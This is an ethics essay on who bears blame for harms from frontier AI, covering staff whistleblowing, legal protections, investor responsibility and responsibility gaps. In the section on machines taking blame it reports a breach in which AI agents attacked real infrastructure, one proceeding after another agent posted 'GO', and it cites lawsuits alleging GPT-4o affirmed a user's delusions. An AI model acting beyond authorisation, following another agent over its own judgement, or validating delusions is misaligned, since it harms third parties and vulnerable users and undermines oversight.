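Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity can be justified. In 1994 aid agencies ran camps in Zaire for refugees from Rwanda, and many perpetrators of the genocide controlled the camps and lived off the aid. Some aid workers left. On Lepora and Goodin's view, those who stayed could be complicit and still be right to stay, because innocent refugees needed them. Safety researchers who stay at reckless companies often defend themselves in the same way.

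### The Challenger engineers

The Challenger disaster is an older example from engineering. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber seals in the rocket joints would stiffen in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a seal failure could kill people. NASA officials objected to the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

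In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), the philosopher Michael Davis argues that Lund was wrong to change his mind, even though he was a manager and managers are supposed to weigh safety against the schedule and the customer's wishes. Davis says that Thiokol needed an engineer in that position, and that engineers' codes of ethics require them to put public safety first. He sees such a code as an agreement among engineers. An engineer who refuses alone may lose out to a colleague who goes along, but if all engineers keep to the code, an employer can't get round a refusal by asking another one.

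AI staff have only a weak version of this agreement. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing, tells its members to report signs of danger and warns them that they may have to blow the whistle if leaders don't act. But people can build AI models without belonging to it, and it can't stop anyone from working. An open letter in July 2026 came closer to what Davis had in mind. After the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But someone can sign such a letter and keep working as before.

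### Refusing, objecting, warning and resigning

An employee's clearest duty concerns her own work. She shouldn't put her name to a claim she believes is false, or carry out a step she thinks is seriously wrong. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval to launch Challenger. Another manager signed it, so the refusal didn't save anyone, but McDonald did not share the blame for the approval.

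The next duty is to object inside the company. An objection is useful when the employee names the danger in writing to someone who can stop the work and asks for an answer. Boisjoly did most of this, but the top NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument, and somebody at Thiokol could have tried to reach them. A vague objection is easier to ignore, although a company that hires people for their judgement should ask them what they mean.

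Philosophers disagree most about when staff must warn outsiders. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed what became the standard conditions. An employee may warn outsiders if the product threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has tried every channel inside the company. She *must* warn them only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial person, and good reason to think the warning will prevent the harm.

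In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Davis objects that these conditions don't fit the best-known cases. Boisjoly became famous for what he told the presidential commission on the disaster, when it was too late to save the crew. Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. He thinks an employee must reveal what she knows, whether or not she expects to succeed, if she works for the company voluntarily, learned of the wrong through her job, and is right to believe that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks.

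De George's and Davis's theories can lead to different conclusions about the OpenAI employees who warned executives by email and got a reply about the schedule. De George would probably have excused them from going public, because they had no particular reason to think it would get the monitors switched on. On Davis's view, a single email was probably not enough if they worked on the tests themselves. Even then, they should have gone to the board's safety committee or a government agency before a newspaper, because a public description of unmonitored hacking tests could have helped attackers.

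Resigning ends a person's contribution, but it also removes an objector from the company. It does the most good when the person says why they are leaving. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He was due to testify to the New York City Council a month later (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). People who knew about the negotiations over a Senate bill on AI safety said that his resignation had largely motivated the bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

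Few resignations have this much effect, and most quiet departures change very little. Someone who resigns but keeps her shares also still profits from what she objected to.

### Whether to work at an AI company at all

Many people who worry about AI first ask whether they should take such a job at all. The careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks some safety, security and policy jobs at AI companies are among the best ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe, partly because the companies have the strongest models and the most computing power. But it expects most jobs there to speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, and it thinks a reasonable rule is to avoid work that mainly does this, with some exceptions. It also warns that colleagues and high pay can make people think less clearly about the risks.

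When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models, he explained his decision. He puts the probability that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He thinks that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster, that nobody has an adequate plan for preventing one, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

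He joined anyway because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It can share evidence of danger, show other companies how to test for it and support regulation. He doesn't regard the company's overall effect as decisive, since he believes a person can do good work even inside an organisation that does harm overall. If he concludes that joining was a mistake, he hopes to say so and leave.

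Carlsmith takes several of the objections seriously. His salary and shares might bias him, his presence might make people trust Anthropic too much, and he might feel less free to speak. So he agreed with Anthropic beforehand that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his work there, and he plans to arrange his finances so he can afford to leave.

On Lepora and Goodin's measure, he knows as much as anyone could but opposes the wrong he might be contributing to. If his bet fails, he can't say that nobody warned him. He would have to argue that the bet was reasonable and that he kept checking it, so his conditions for leaving matter more than his good intentions.

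Some critics argue that engineers should never work at a leading AI company. In their view, these companies mainly speed up progress towards machines that nobody can control, and most of their safety research helps that work continue or makes it look acceptable. They doubt that staff can steer a company against its financial interests. They also doubt that staff should stay in order to raise the alarm later, because junior staff may never see the crucial evidence, and someone who waits for perfect proof may wait too long.

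Other critics say that working on AI is worse than working for a tobacco company, since tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and a superhuman AI might kill everyone. Defenders answer that tobacco staff know what cigarettes do, while most AI staff don't believe they are building something that will kill people. The critics then accuse them of negligence, which seems the better charge because AI staff have usually heard the arguments about the danger, often from their own chief executives. But it doesn't fit one Anthropic employee who makes models more capable and has plainly thought about the danger. That employee thinks the work reduces the risk overall but sees about a 25% chance that it is an immensely harmful mistake, and would need a very good argument for accepting those odds on other people's behalf.

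Much of this dispute comes from disagreement about what the wrong is. A payroll manager has almost nothing to do with a single reckless release, but if the wrong is the whole race to build dangerous systems, she contributes to it every day, as does nearly everyone at the company. The harshest critics therefore have to show that the whole enterprise is wrong, which is much harder than showing that OpenAI should have switched on its monitors.

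### Staff who doubt that their models are safe

By late 2026, some of this worry had spread well beyond people who refuse the jobs. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Some employees fear executives will choose profit over safety.

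OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports this point, since a model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of the damage. Staff who build such a model can't assume that they have harmed nobody just because the public never uses it.

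An employee who distrusts the executives but keeps building for them seems more to blame if things go wrong than a colleague who trusts them, because she knows more. But she is also more likely to object, and it would be perverse to blame her for paying attention. Her blame should depend more on what she does about her doubts than on having them. Talking anonymously to a reporter counts for something, though an executive can ignore an anonymous doubt more easily than a signed memo.

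### The dismissals at OpenAI

Many employees think they could lose their job for signing a memo. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up.

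Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. Forlini reported her reply that the company had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department never removed it, though she had asked it to.

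In a joint letter, they wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They also denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's new models to the press.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, more than once and in ways that went beyond their work with METR. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In an internal memo it gave to NPR, the company says it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agrees with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued access for outside assessors.

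Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations. Both could be partly true, since a company may punish a real breach of its rules more severely when it finds the person troublesome. Wang's case may differ from the other two. OpenAI has some reason not to discuss former employees in public, but it could tell the three in writing what they did. Balesni has invited it to do so.

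Earlier disputes at OpenAI have followed a similar course. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In an interview that thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, former researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about poor security. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after the press reported on it.

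Speaking up doesn't always end badly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company has no plan yet. Hubinger was still working there in November.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. An AI company can take a serious risk without doing anything illegal, so these laws may not protect employees who report it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called whistleblower protection a key way to make AI companies more transparent, and California passed a law with such protections, SB 53, later that year.

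SB 53, in force since January 2026, added whistleblower protections only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company who can deal with it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report. If the law applied to the medicine company, it would cover the tester and probably the safety researcher, but not the payroll worker and perhaps not the engineer. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees and weakened the safeguards.

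The danger must also meet a threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If an employee feared that a chatbot was harming distressed teenagers one at a time, the harm might well fall below that threshold. The law also doesn't protect someone who takes concerns about a lawful risk to a newspaper.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. It would protect whistleblowers who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had not broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Both were still proposals in August, as was a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, which has its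 own whistleblower rules.

Other proposals could weaken California's SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state laws. Whether SB 53's protections for employees survived would depend on the final wording.

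European staff have had broader protection since August 2026, when the EU's general whistleblower rules began to cover breaches of its AI Act. These rules protect contractors and job applicants as well as employees. If an employer treats someone worse after they make a report, it has to prove that it did so for another reason. But the rules cover only breaches of the law, and they generally require people to go to the authorities before the press unless the danger is urgent.

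### Does fear excuse silence?

Fear is a better excuse for staying silent when people have more to lose, and a worse one when their silence puts others in more danger. Someone who might lose her home has a good excuse for saying nothing about a minor fault, but someone who might only miss a bonus has hardly any excuse for saying nothing about a product that could kill children. We also can't expect people to ruin themselves by speaking up when it wouldn't help.

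Most AI researchers are well paid, and many could find another job within weeks. Dismissal is a much smaller threat to them than it was to Boisjoly, whose career in the rocket industry ended after he testified. Fear of losing one's job is therefore a weaker excuse in this industry than in most.

But some employees cannot easily change jobs. A foreign employee on the most common US visa for skilled workers has about 60 days after leaving a job to find a new sponsor or leave the country. A safety researcher whose employer has publicly accused her of a breach of trust may be unwelcome at the few companies with similar jobs. Shares can also make leaving harder, although this excuse is partly of the employee's own making. Someone who takes on a mortgage that only her shares can pay for makes it harder for herself to be honest, and Carlsmith's plan to stay financially able to leave shows that people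 can foresee this problem.

Even an employee who fears dismissal can usually do something that carries little risk. She can ask in writing who decided to leave the monitors off, or decline to sign a summary she thinks is misleading. Fear is a weaker excuse for not taking these steps than for not calling a journalist, which is riskier, so an employee who did nothing of the kind has little defence.

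Staff also face less risk when they act together. In November 2023, the threat by OpenAI's staff to leave helped bring Altman back. A threat on that scale would be hard to organise over a testing schedule, and most staff would never hear about the dispute. But a safety team of thirty could jointly refuse to approve a test without monitoring, and the company would find it much harder to dismiss all of them than one. Senior researchers are in the best position to organise a joint refusal, because they have the most money and job offers, and losing them would hurt the company most. If they stay silent, they deserve more blame than junior colleagues who were waiting to see what they would do.

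## The view that investors share the blame

Investors provide the money that pays for the staff's work. AI companies also spend enormous sums on computing, so a reckless release usually depends on someone being willing to finance it. Investors can also attach conditions to their money, as the medicine company's investor did by making its next payment depend on a launch before the end of the quarter.

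But "investor" can mean Microsoft, which has helped OpenAI review its models, or a nurse whose pension fund owns a little Microsoft stock. It would be unreasonable to blame them equally.

### Four kinds of investor

| Investor | What it knows | What it can change | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner with a board seat, a veto or a review role | Often a lot, including test results if it reviews products | Can object to a release and sometimes stop it | A share of the profits, and often technology or sales for its own business |
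| Venture fund that supplies new capital | What the founders tell it, and whatever else it asks for before paying | The size, timing and conditions of its payments | Many times its stake if the company succeeds |
| Buyer of traded shares | What the company and the press make public | A few votes, if the shares carry any | Dividends and a higher share price |
| Saver in an index fund | Often not even that the fund owns the company | Which fund to use | A tiny part of the same gains |

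A venture fund's money goes to the company, which can spend it on engineers and computers. Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange usually pays the previous owner, and the company receives nothing. When someone buys newly issued shares as a company goes public, the money goes to the company, as it does with a venture fund.

Index funds buy shares in every company on a list, so nobody picks the companies for their conduct. The fund's manager normally votes the shares. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest index fund managers cast about a quarter of the votes at big American companies. If index investors have neglected a duty to question a reckless board, the managers are mostly at fault rather than the savers. Even the managers would have limited power at Anthropic, where the founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on most shareholder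 matters.

Investors can have influence beyond their formal rights. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but its offer to hire the staff helped bring Altman back.

### Paying for it, hurrying it and keeping quiet

The simplest argument for blaming investors, that they made the harm possible, is a good one only when they knew, or should have known, that the company was taking unreasonable risks. Anyone who gave the company money it needed made the harm possible, but the same money also paid for the testers. Each new investment is a new choice, so a fund that invests again after learning that testing was cut short has a weaker excuse than it had the first time.

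Pressing for speed is more serious because it makes a particular shortcut more likely. The medicine company's investor could easily foresee that its deadline would create pressure to cut anything that might delay the launch, including safety tests. It could instead have made the payment depend on completing those tests. The investor is to blame for setting a careless condition, even if it meant no harm, but it is less to blame than a manager who hid the testers' advice.

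The parents of Adam Raine make a stronger accusation. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that investors pressed OpenAI to release GPT-4o sooner, knowing that the company would shorten tests and overrule requests for delay. They are suing up to ten of these investors as "John Doe" because they don't yet know the investors' identities, which makes the accusation hard to assess. If the Raines find messages in which an investor demanded an earlier date and accepted less testing, that investor will be about as blameworthy as an executive who did the same.

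Investors can also be to blame for failing to use the influence they have. Shareholders usually reply that one holding makes no difference. This is largely right about selling shares, because when a worried shareholder sells, somebody less worried buys, and the company carries on. In *The Ethics of Investing* (2008), the philosopher Joakim Sandberg doubts that avoiding the shares of bad companies achieves much and would rather investors asked how they could make a difference.

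Voting can achieve more than selling shares. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare the two strategies in a mathematical model. If most investors care about the harm a company does to others, voting leads to the socially best result and selling doesn't. If most are selfish, selling works better, but neither generally leads to that result. Even a small shareholder can sometimes win. In 2021 the fund Engine No. 1, which held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded enough larger shareholders to put three of its candidates on the oil company's board.

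That campaign took a lot of money and expertise, which an ordinary shareholder doesn't have. She does little wrong by leaving such campaigns to others, but she should at least vote for a sensible safety proposal if one is on the ballot. A large fund that votes against such a proposal without reading it has much less excuse.

### Can investors share the blame without being at fault?

Amy Sepinwall denies that companies themselves can be blamed, but she thinks some of their members can share responsibility for a company's wrong without being at fault. In *Guilty by Proxy* (2012), she argues that senior executives' position ties them so closely to the company that they should answer for its crimes, even if they neither took part in them nor carelessly let them happen.

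If extended to investors, her argument would best fit a partner that publicly identifies with the company's work. Microsoft (2023), for example, described its long-term collaboration with OpenAI as based on a shared commitment to developing advanced AI responsibly. A saver who has never heard of the company has no such tie to it.

Even for close partners, the relationship seems to create a duty to explain what happened and help put it right, rather than a share of the blame. If Microsoft had studied a model carefully and approved it on evidence that OpenAI had secretly falsified, most people would want Microsoft to help the victims but would blame OpenAI.

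Shareholders sometimes answer that the law already settles the matter by giving them limited liability. They can lose what they invested, but they normally don't have to pay the company's debts. A fund that invests $10 million in a company can lose only $10 million, even if the company causes $1 billion of harm. Courts set this protection aside only in unusual cases. In Florida, for instance, a court must find that the shareholder dominated the company and used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this caused the injury.

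Limited liability exists to encourage investment, so whether shareholders are legally liable doesn't show whether they deserve blame. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a different rule, under which shareholders would cover the unpaid claims of people the company had injured, in proportion to their holdings. If the medicine company owed the victims $30 million more than it had, someone with 1% of the shares would pay $300,000, even if they were completely blameless. Under the present rule, the fund that set the launch deadline might be to blame and still pay nothing.

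### Did Microsoft approve GPT-4o?

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent months telling ChatGPT that people were spying on him and trying to kill him. Her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft that December, alleging that GPT-4o had confirmed his delusions and turned him against her.

The estate accuses Microsoft of approving the 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated" (Fortune, 2025). It alleges that Microsoft reviewed the model and signed off on it (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*, 2025). It also claims that Microsoft "directly benefited" from selling the model and is liable for harm it could have foreseen (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.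 Microsoft declined to comment at the time.

There is some independent evidence that Microsoft helped review OpenAI's models. In its 2023 account, Microsoft describes a joint Deployment Safety Board, with procedures dating from 2021, that examined sufficiently capable models before their first release. The board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also ran a separate safety review before putting a model into its own products. In its safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for helping with "safe deployment".

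So Microsoft probably saw at least some of the safety evidence for GPT-4o. But it may not have known how long the tests had taken, and OpenAI might have released the model even if Microsoft had objected. The joint review didn't always come first, either. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tried out an early version of GPT-4 in India before the joint board reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

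If the estate is right that Microsoft approved the model knowing that nobody had tested it properly, Microsoft is to blame mainly as a reviewer. A reviewer with no shares in OpenAI would have done the same wrong. Microsoft's investment matters because it gave the company a reason to want the model released, which should have made it more careful about its own judgement. The estate would still have to show that the missing tests mattered, since the tests OpenAI rushed were mostly about catastrophic dangers, not about people with delusions.

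The case that the estate of Soelberg's mother brought against OpenAI and Microsoft seems to have still been pending in April 2026. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* records that a federal judge let Soelberg's own estate continue a separate suit that month, because he doubted that the mother's case would resolve the claims in it. No court is known to have decided what Microsoft knew about the tests.

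Other plaintiffs have left Microsoft out. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026), filed that July in a federal court in Florida, names OpenAI's companies and Altman as defendants. This is weak evidence of Microsoft's innocence, because lawyers choose defendants for many reasons, but it suggests that owning part of OpenAI is not an obvious basis for a claim.

### Google and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had become deeply attached to one of them, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. Google has defended itself by saying that it was only an investor and a supplier.

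The 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises Garcia's account. The judge had to treat her factual claims as true at that stage to decide whether the case could go on.

On this account, the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot model, LaMDA, while they worked at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it publicly, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google staff had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The founders left that November and started Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with specialised computing and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, just over five months after Sewell's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave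 Google a licence to its model. Google also rehired the founders and gave up the note.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to helping it do wrong. In May 2025 the judge dismissed only Garcia's claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest of the case continue. Her ruling examines three accusations against Google in particular:

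- that it had supplied a defective component of the app and had helped to build it in;
- that it had knowingly given substantial help to Character Technologies' wrongdoing;
- that it had unfairly enriched itself, if it had received Sewell's personal data.

The claim about knowing help required Garcia to show that Google actually knew the product was defective, not just that it was careless. The judge thought Google's internal research on LaMDA made such knowledge plausible. She also distinguished Google's help from routine services anyone can buy, because Google had allegedly tailored its computing to Character Technologies' needs, and the app could not have existed without it.

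Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that, after the ruling, a Google spokesperson said Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed any part of the app. TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role* reports that Google also denied having an ownership stake. This denial is consistent with Garcia's account that Google gave up the note in 2024, but it doesn't address her complaint about Google's earlier conduct.

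Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider any evidence from Google about what either company had fixed since 2021. If Google reasonably believed that Character Technologies had dealt with the danger, it may not have known that the app was defective.

No trial tested this. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Companies may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlements don't show that Google was to blame.

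If Garcia's account is accurate, though, Google is in a worse moral position than most investors, because it judged a similar product too risky to release under its own name and then helped others run one. But by 2023 Google had also released its own chatbot based on LaMDA, which complicates the accusation. Its engineers may have solved the earlier problems, or ChatGPT's success may have made Google less cautious. If the engineers had solved the problems, Google would have a decent excuse for helping Character Technologies too, provided it had checked that the app had similar protections for children.

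### Owing repair without being to blame

People often object that investors keep the profits from a harmful tradeoff whether or not they knew about it. This is more a reason to ask them for money than to blame them. Someone who inherits a stolen painting should give it back even though she didn't steal it.

The political theorist Daniel Butt defends a broader version of this idea in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), arguing that people who innocently gain from an injustice can owe its victims compensation. The philosopher Robert Fullinwider gives an example that weighs against this view. Your neighbour pays workers to pave a drive, but while you are on holiday a prankster sends them to your house, and they pave yours instead. You have gained from a wrong done to your neighbour, but it isn't obvious that you must pay for paving you never asked for.

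Investors differ from the owner of the drive because they chose to seek a profit. Avia Pasternak, another political theorist, argued in *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing* (2014) that willingly accepting gains from wrongdoing affects what people owe. Her argument applies better to a venture fund that has read about the wrong than to a saver whose employer picked the pension scheme.

The amount an innocent investor owes should depend on how much they gained from the wrong itself. Suppose the medicine company made $2 million more by launching early than it would have after six weeks of testing. A fund that owned a tenth of the company gained $200,000 from the shortcut, and a saver who owned a millionth gained $2. If both were innocent, they would owe at most those sums. But the fund set the deadline, so it may owe the child's family much more than it gained. People who wrongfully injure someone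 have to repair the injury even if they made nothing from it.

The gain from a shortcut is usually much smaller than the gain from the whole business. The Raines say that OpenAI's value rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in less than a year after it launched GPT-4o. Even if OpenAI launched some weeks too early, most of that increase would probably have come anyway. It can also be hard to find who has the money, because an investor who gained may have sold at the higher price to a buyer who has gained nothing.

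The Florida judge took a narrower view of profiting than Butt does. She let the claim about Sewell's data continue because Google might have received the data directly, but she rejected the idea that Google owed Garcia anything merely for access to models that Character Technologies had trained on users' data. That indirect gain was not enough under Florida law, but it might still create a moral duty, especially if Google knew where the gain had come from.

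### Do huge spending commitments make companies hurry?

AI companies now commit to paying suppliers far more money than they have. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that the companies will not be able to slow down because they have committed so much money.

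A company with large fixed payments has to keep increasing its revenue to meet them, which makes every delay more expensive. If Anthropic paid the full $517 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $1 billion a week. But delaying one model by a week wouldn't cost it $1 billion, because customers would keep paying for older models. The payments probably put less pressure on a decision to test for another week than on a decision to stop developing new models for a year.

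Investors do set deadlines that companies meet. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank reserved the right to halve a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI did so that October. This is good evidence that investors can hurry an AI company, but the deadline was for a legal change, not for releasing a model.

There is much less evidence about safety decisions. People who describe the rush to release GPT-4o mostly mention Google's conference, and the executives who answered the warning about monitoring reportedly cited the release schedule. A schedule may well reflect investors' expectations, but nobody has published a contract or message that connects either decision to a payment. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, even though it had promised the previous autumn to buy $250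 billion of computing from Microsoft.

Better evidence would be a financing agreement that pays out on a model's release, or board papers showing that directors rejected a delay because a payment was due. Even then, the executives who signed the agreement would have little excuse, since they accepted the pressure in advance. The investors and suppliers would share the blame if they knew, or should have known, that the company could keep up its payments only by cutting its tests short.

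## The view that part of the blame falls on no one

Some philosophers think that if everyone involved in a harmful release, from the engineers to the investors, has at least a partial excuse, then part of the blame belongs to nobody. They give two reasons. One is that AI systems behave in ways their makers can't predict or control. The other is that an organisation can divide a decision among so many people that each of them acts reasonably and the result is still terrible, which could happen just as easily in a company that has nothing to do with AI.

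### A machine that its makers can't predict

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, we normally hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can act in ways its manufacturer couldn't have foreseen. It is hard to hold the manufacturer responsible for actions it doesn't control. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

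Matthias is right about particular outputs, but people are often to blame for harm they couldn't have predicted in detail. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite or control it once it is out, but they did control whether to open the cage. A company that releases a system it can't control has made a similar choice.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that AI does not necessarily create a responsibility gap. According to the chapter, developers have a duty to think even harder than other designers about what might go wrong, because they often can't predict what their systems will decide.

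If the risk of releasing a system was too high, the people who released it are to blame. If the risk was small and they had tested the system carefully, the harm may have been a misfortune. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of such a misfortune, a freak stampede in a town centre in which neither the pedestrians nor the police nor the local government were at fault.

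This answers most of Matthias's argument, but it implies that if a slightly careless release kills 200 people, the staff are only slightly to blame. Many people feel that 200 deaths call for more blame than that. This feeling may partly reflect the size of the loss, which is a good reason to compensate the families generously but isn't good evidence that anyone behaved worse.

### Could the AI system take the missing blame?

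Another way to fill the gap would be to blame the machine. The handbook chapter calls this absurd for present systems, because praise and punishment make sense only for something they can affect mentally or physically. It leaves open whether future machines might qualify. List sees no conceptual reason why a sophisticated robot couldn't one day judge its options morally and act on its judgement.

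The Hugging Face breach makes this question more concrete. OpenAI published fragments of its agents' written reasoning. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents declined to take part, and one described the hacking as "clearly unethical".

A model trained on human writing might produce these sentences without understanding them, though they look like moral judgements and the refusals look like acting on those judgements. Even if the agents did understand the sentences, blaming the agents wouldn't reduce anyone else's blame.

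The South Korean philosopher Hyungrae Noh accepts that AI systems lack intentions and moral understanding. BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm* reports that he would still share responsibility among developers, users and the AI systems themselves, even for harm that nobody expected. They would share a duty to correct errors quickly and prevent them from happening again.

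This proposal is about forward-looking responsibility, and it makes sense for people. The machine's share is harder to make sense of. An agent can stop when a task seems broken, or report a fault, but only if somebody has trained it to do so and somebody reads the report. Its duty therefore seems to be a duty of its developers. There is also a risk that a company will welcome sharing the blame with a machine that can't pay damages, resign or apologise.

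### A bad outcome without a culprit

The other argument for unassigned blame doesn't depend on machines. Using game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, study what they call responsibility voids. A void is an outcome that several people's actions produce together but for which none of them is responsible. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions:

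- she can act intentionally and tell right from wrong;
- what she did was one of the causes of the outcome;
- she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make her a cause of it.

Their simplest example is two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say at which of two places. A version with higher stakes might involve two engineers, Dana and Eli, who are on call in different buildings when an AI agent starts attacking another company. The agent uses two network links, and the attack will stop only if both go down. Each engineer has time to cut only one link, and they can't contact each other.

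| | Eli cuts link A | Eli cuts link B |
|---|---|---|
| Dana cuts link A | The attack continues | The attack stops |
| Dana cuts link B | The attack stops | The attack continues |

Dana has no idea which link Eli will choose, so whichever link she cuts, the chance of failure is one half. Eli is in the same position. They both cut link A, and the attack continues. Neither had a better option, so neither is to blame.

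But someone wrote the instructions for on-call staff. A single line telling Dana to cut A and Eli to cut B would have reduced the chance of failure from one half to almost nothing. If that person should have seen the need for it, they are to blame and there is no void. The void appears only if we ignore everything before the last few minutes. Once we include earlier decisions, there is a void only if everyone involved in them also had a good excuse, for example because nobody could reasonably have expected the engineers to lose contact.

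In a case like this, where people are trying to do their part in a common task, a void arises only if somebody made a reasonable mistake about the facts or about what a colleague would do. If the mistake was careless, the careless person is to blame. Braham and van Hees think such voids are rare in committees but are less confident about people who act separately.

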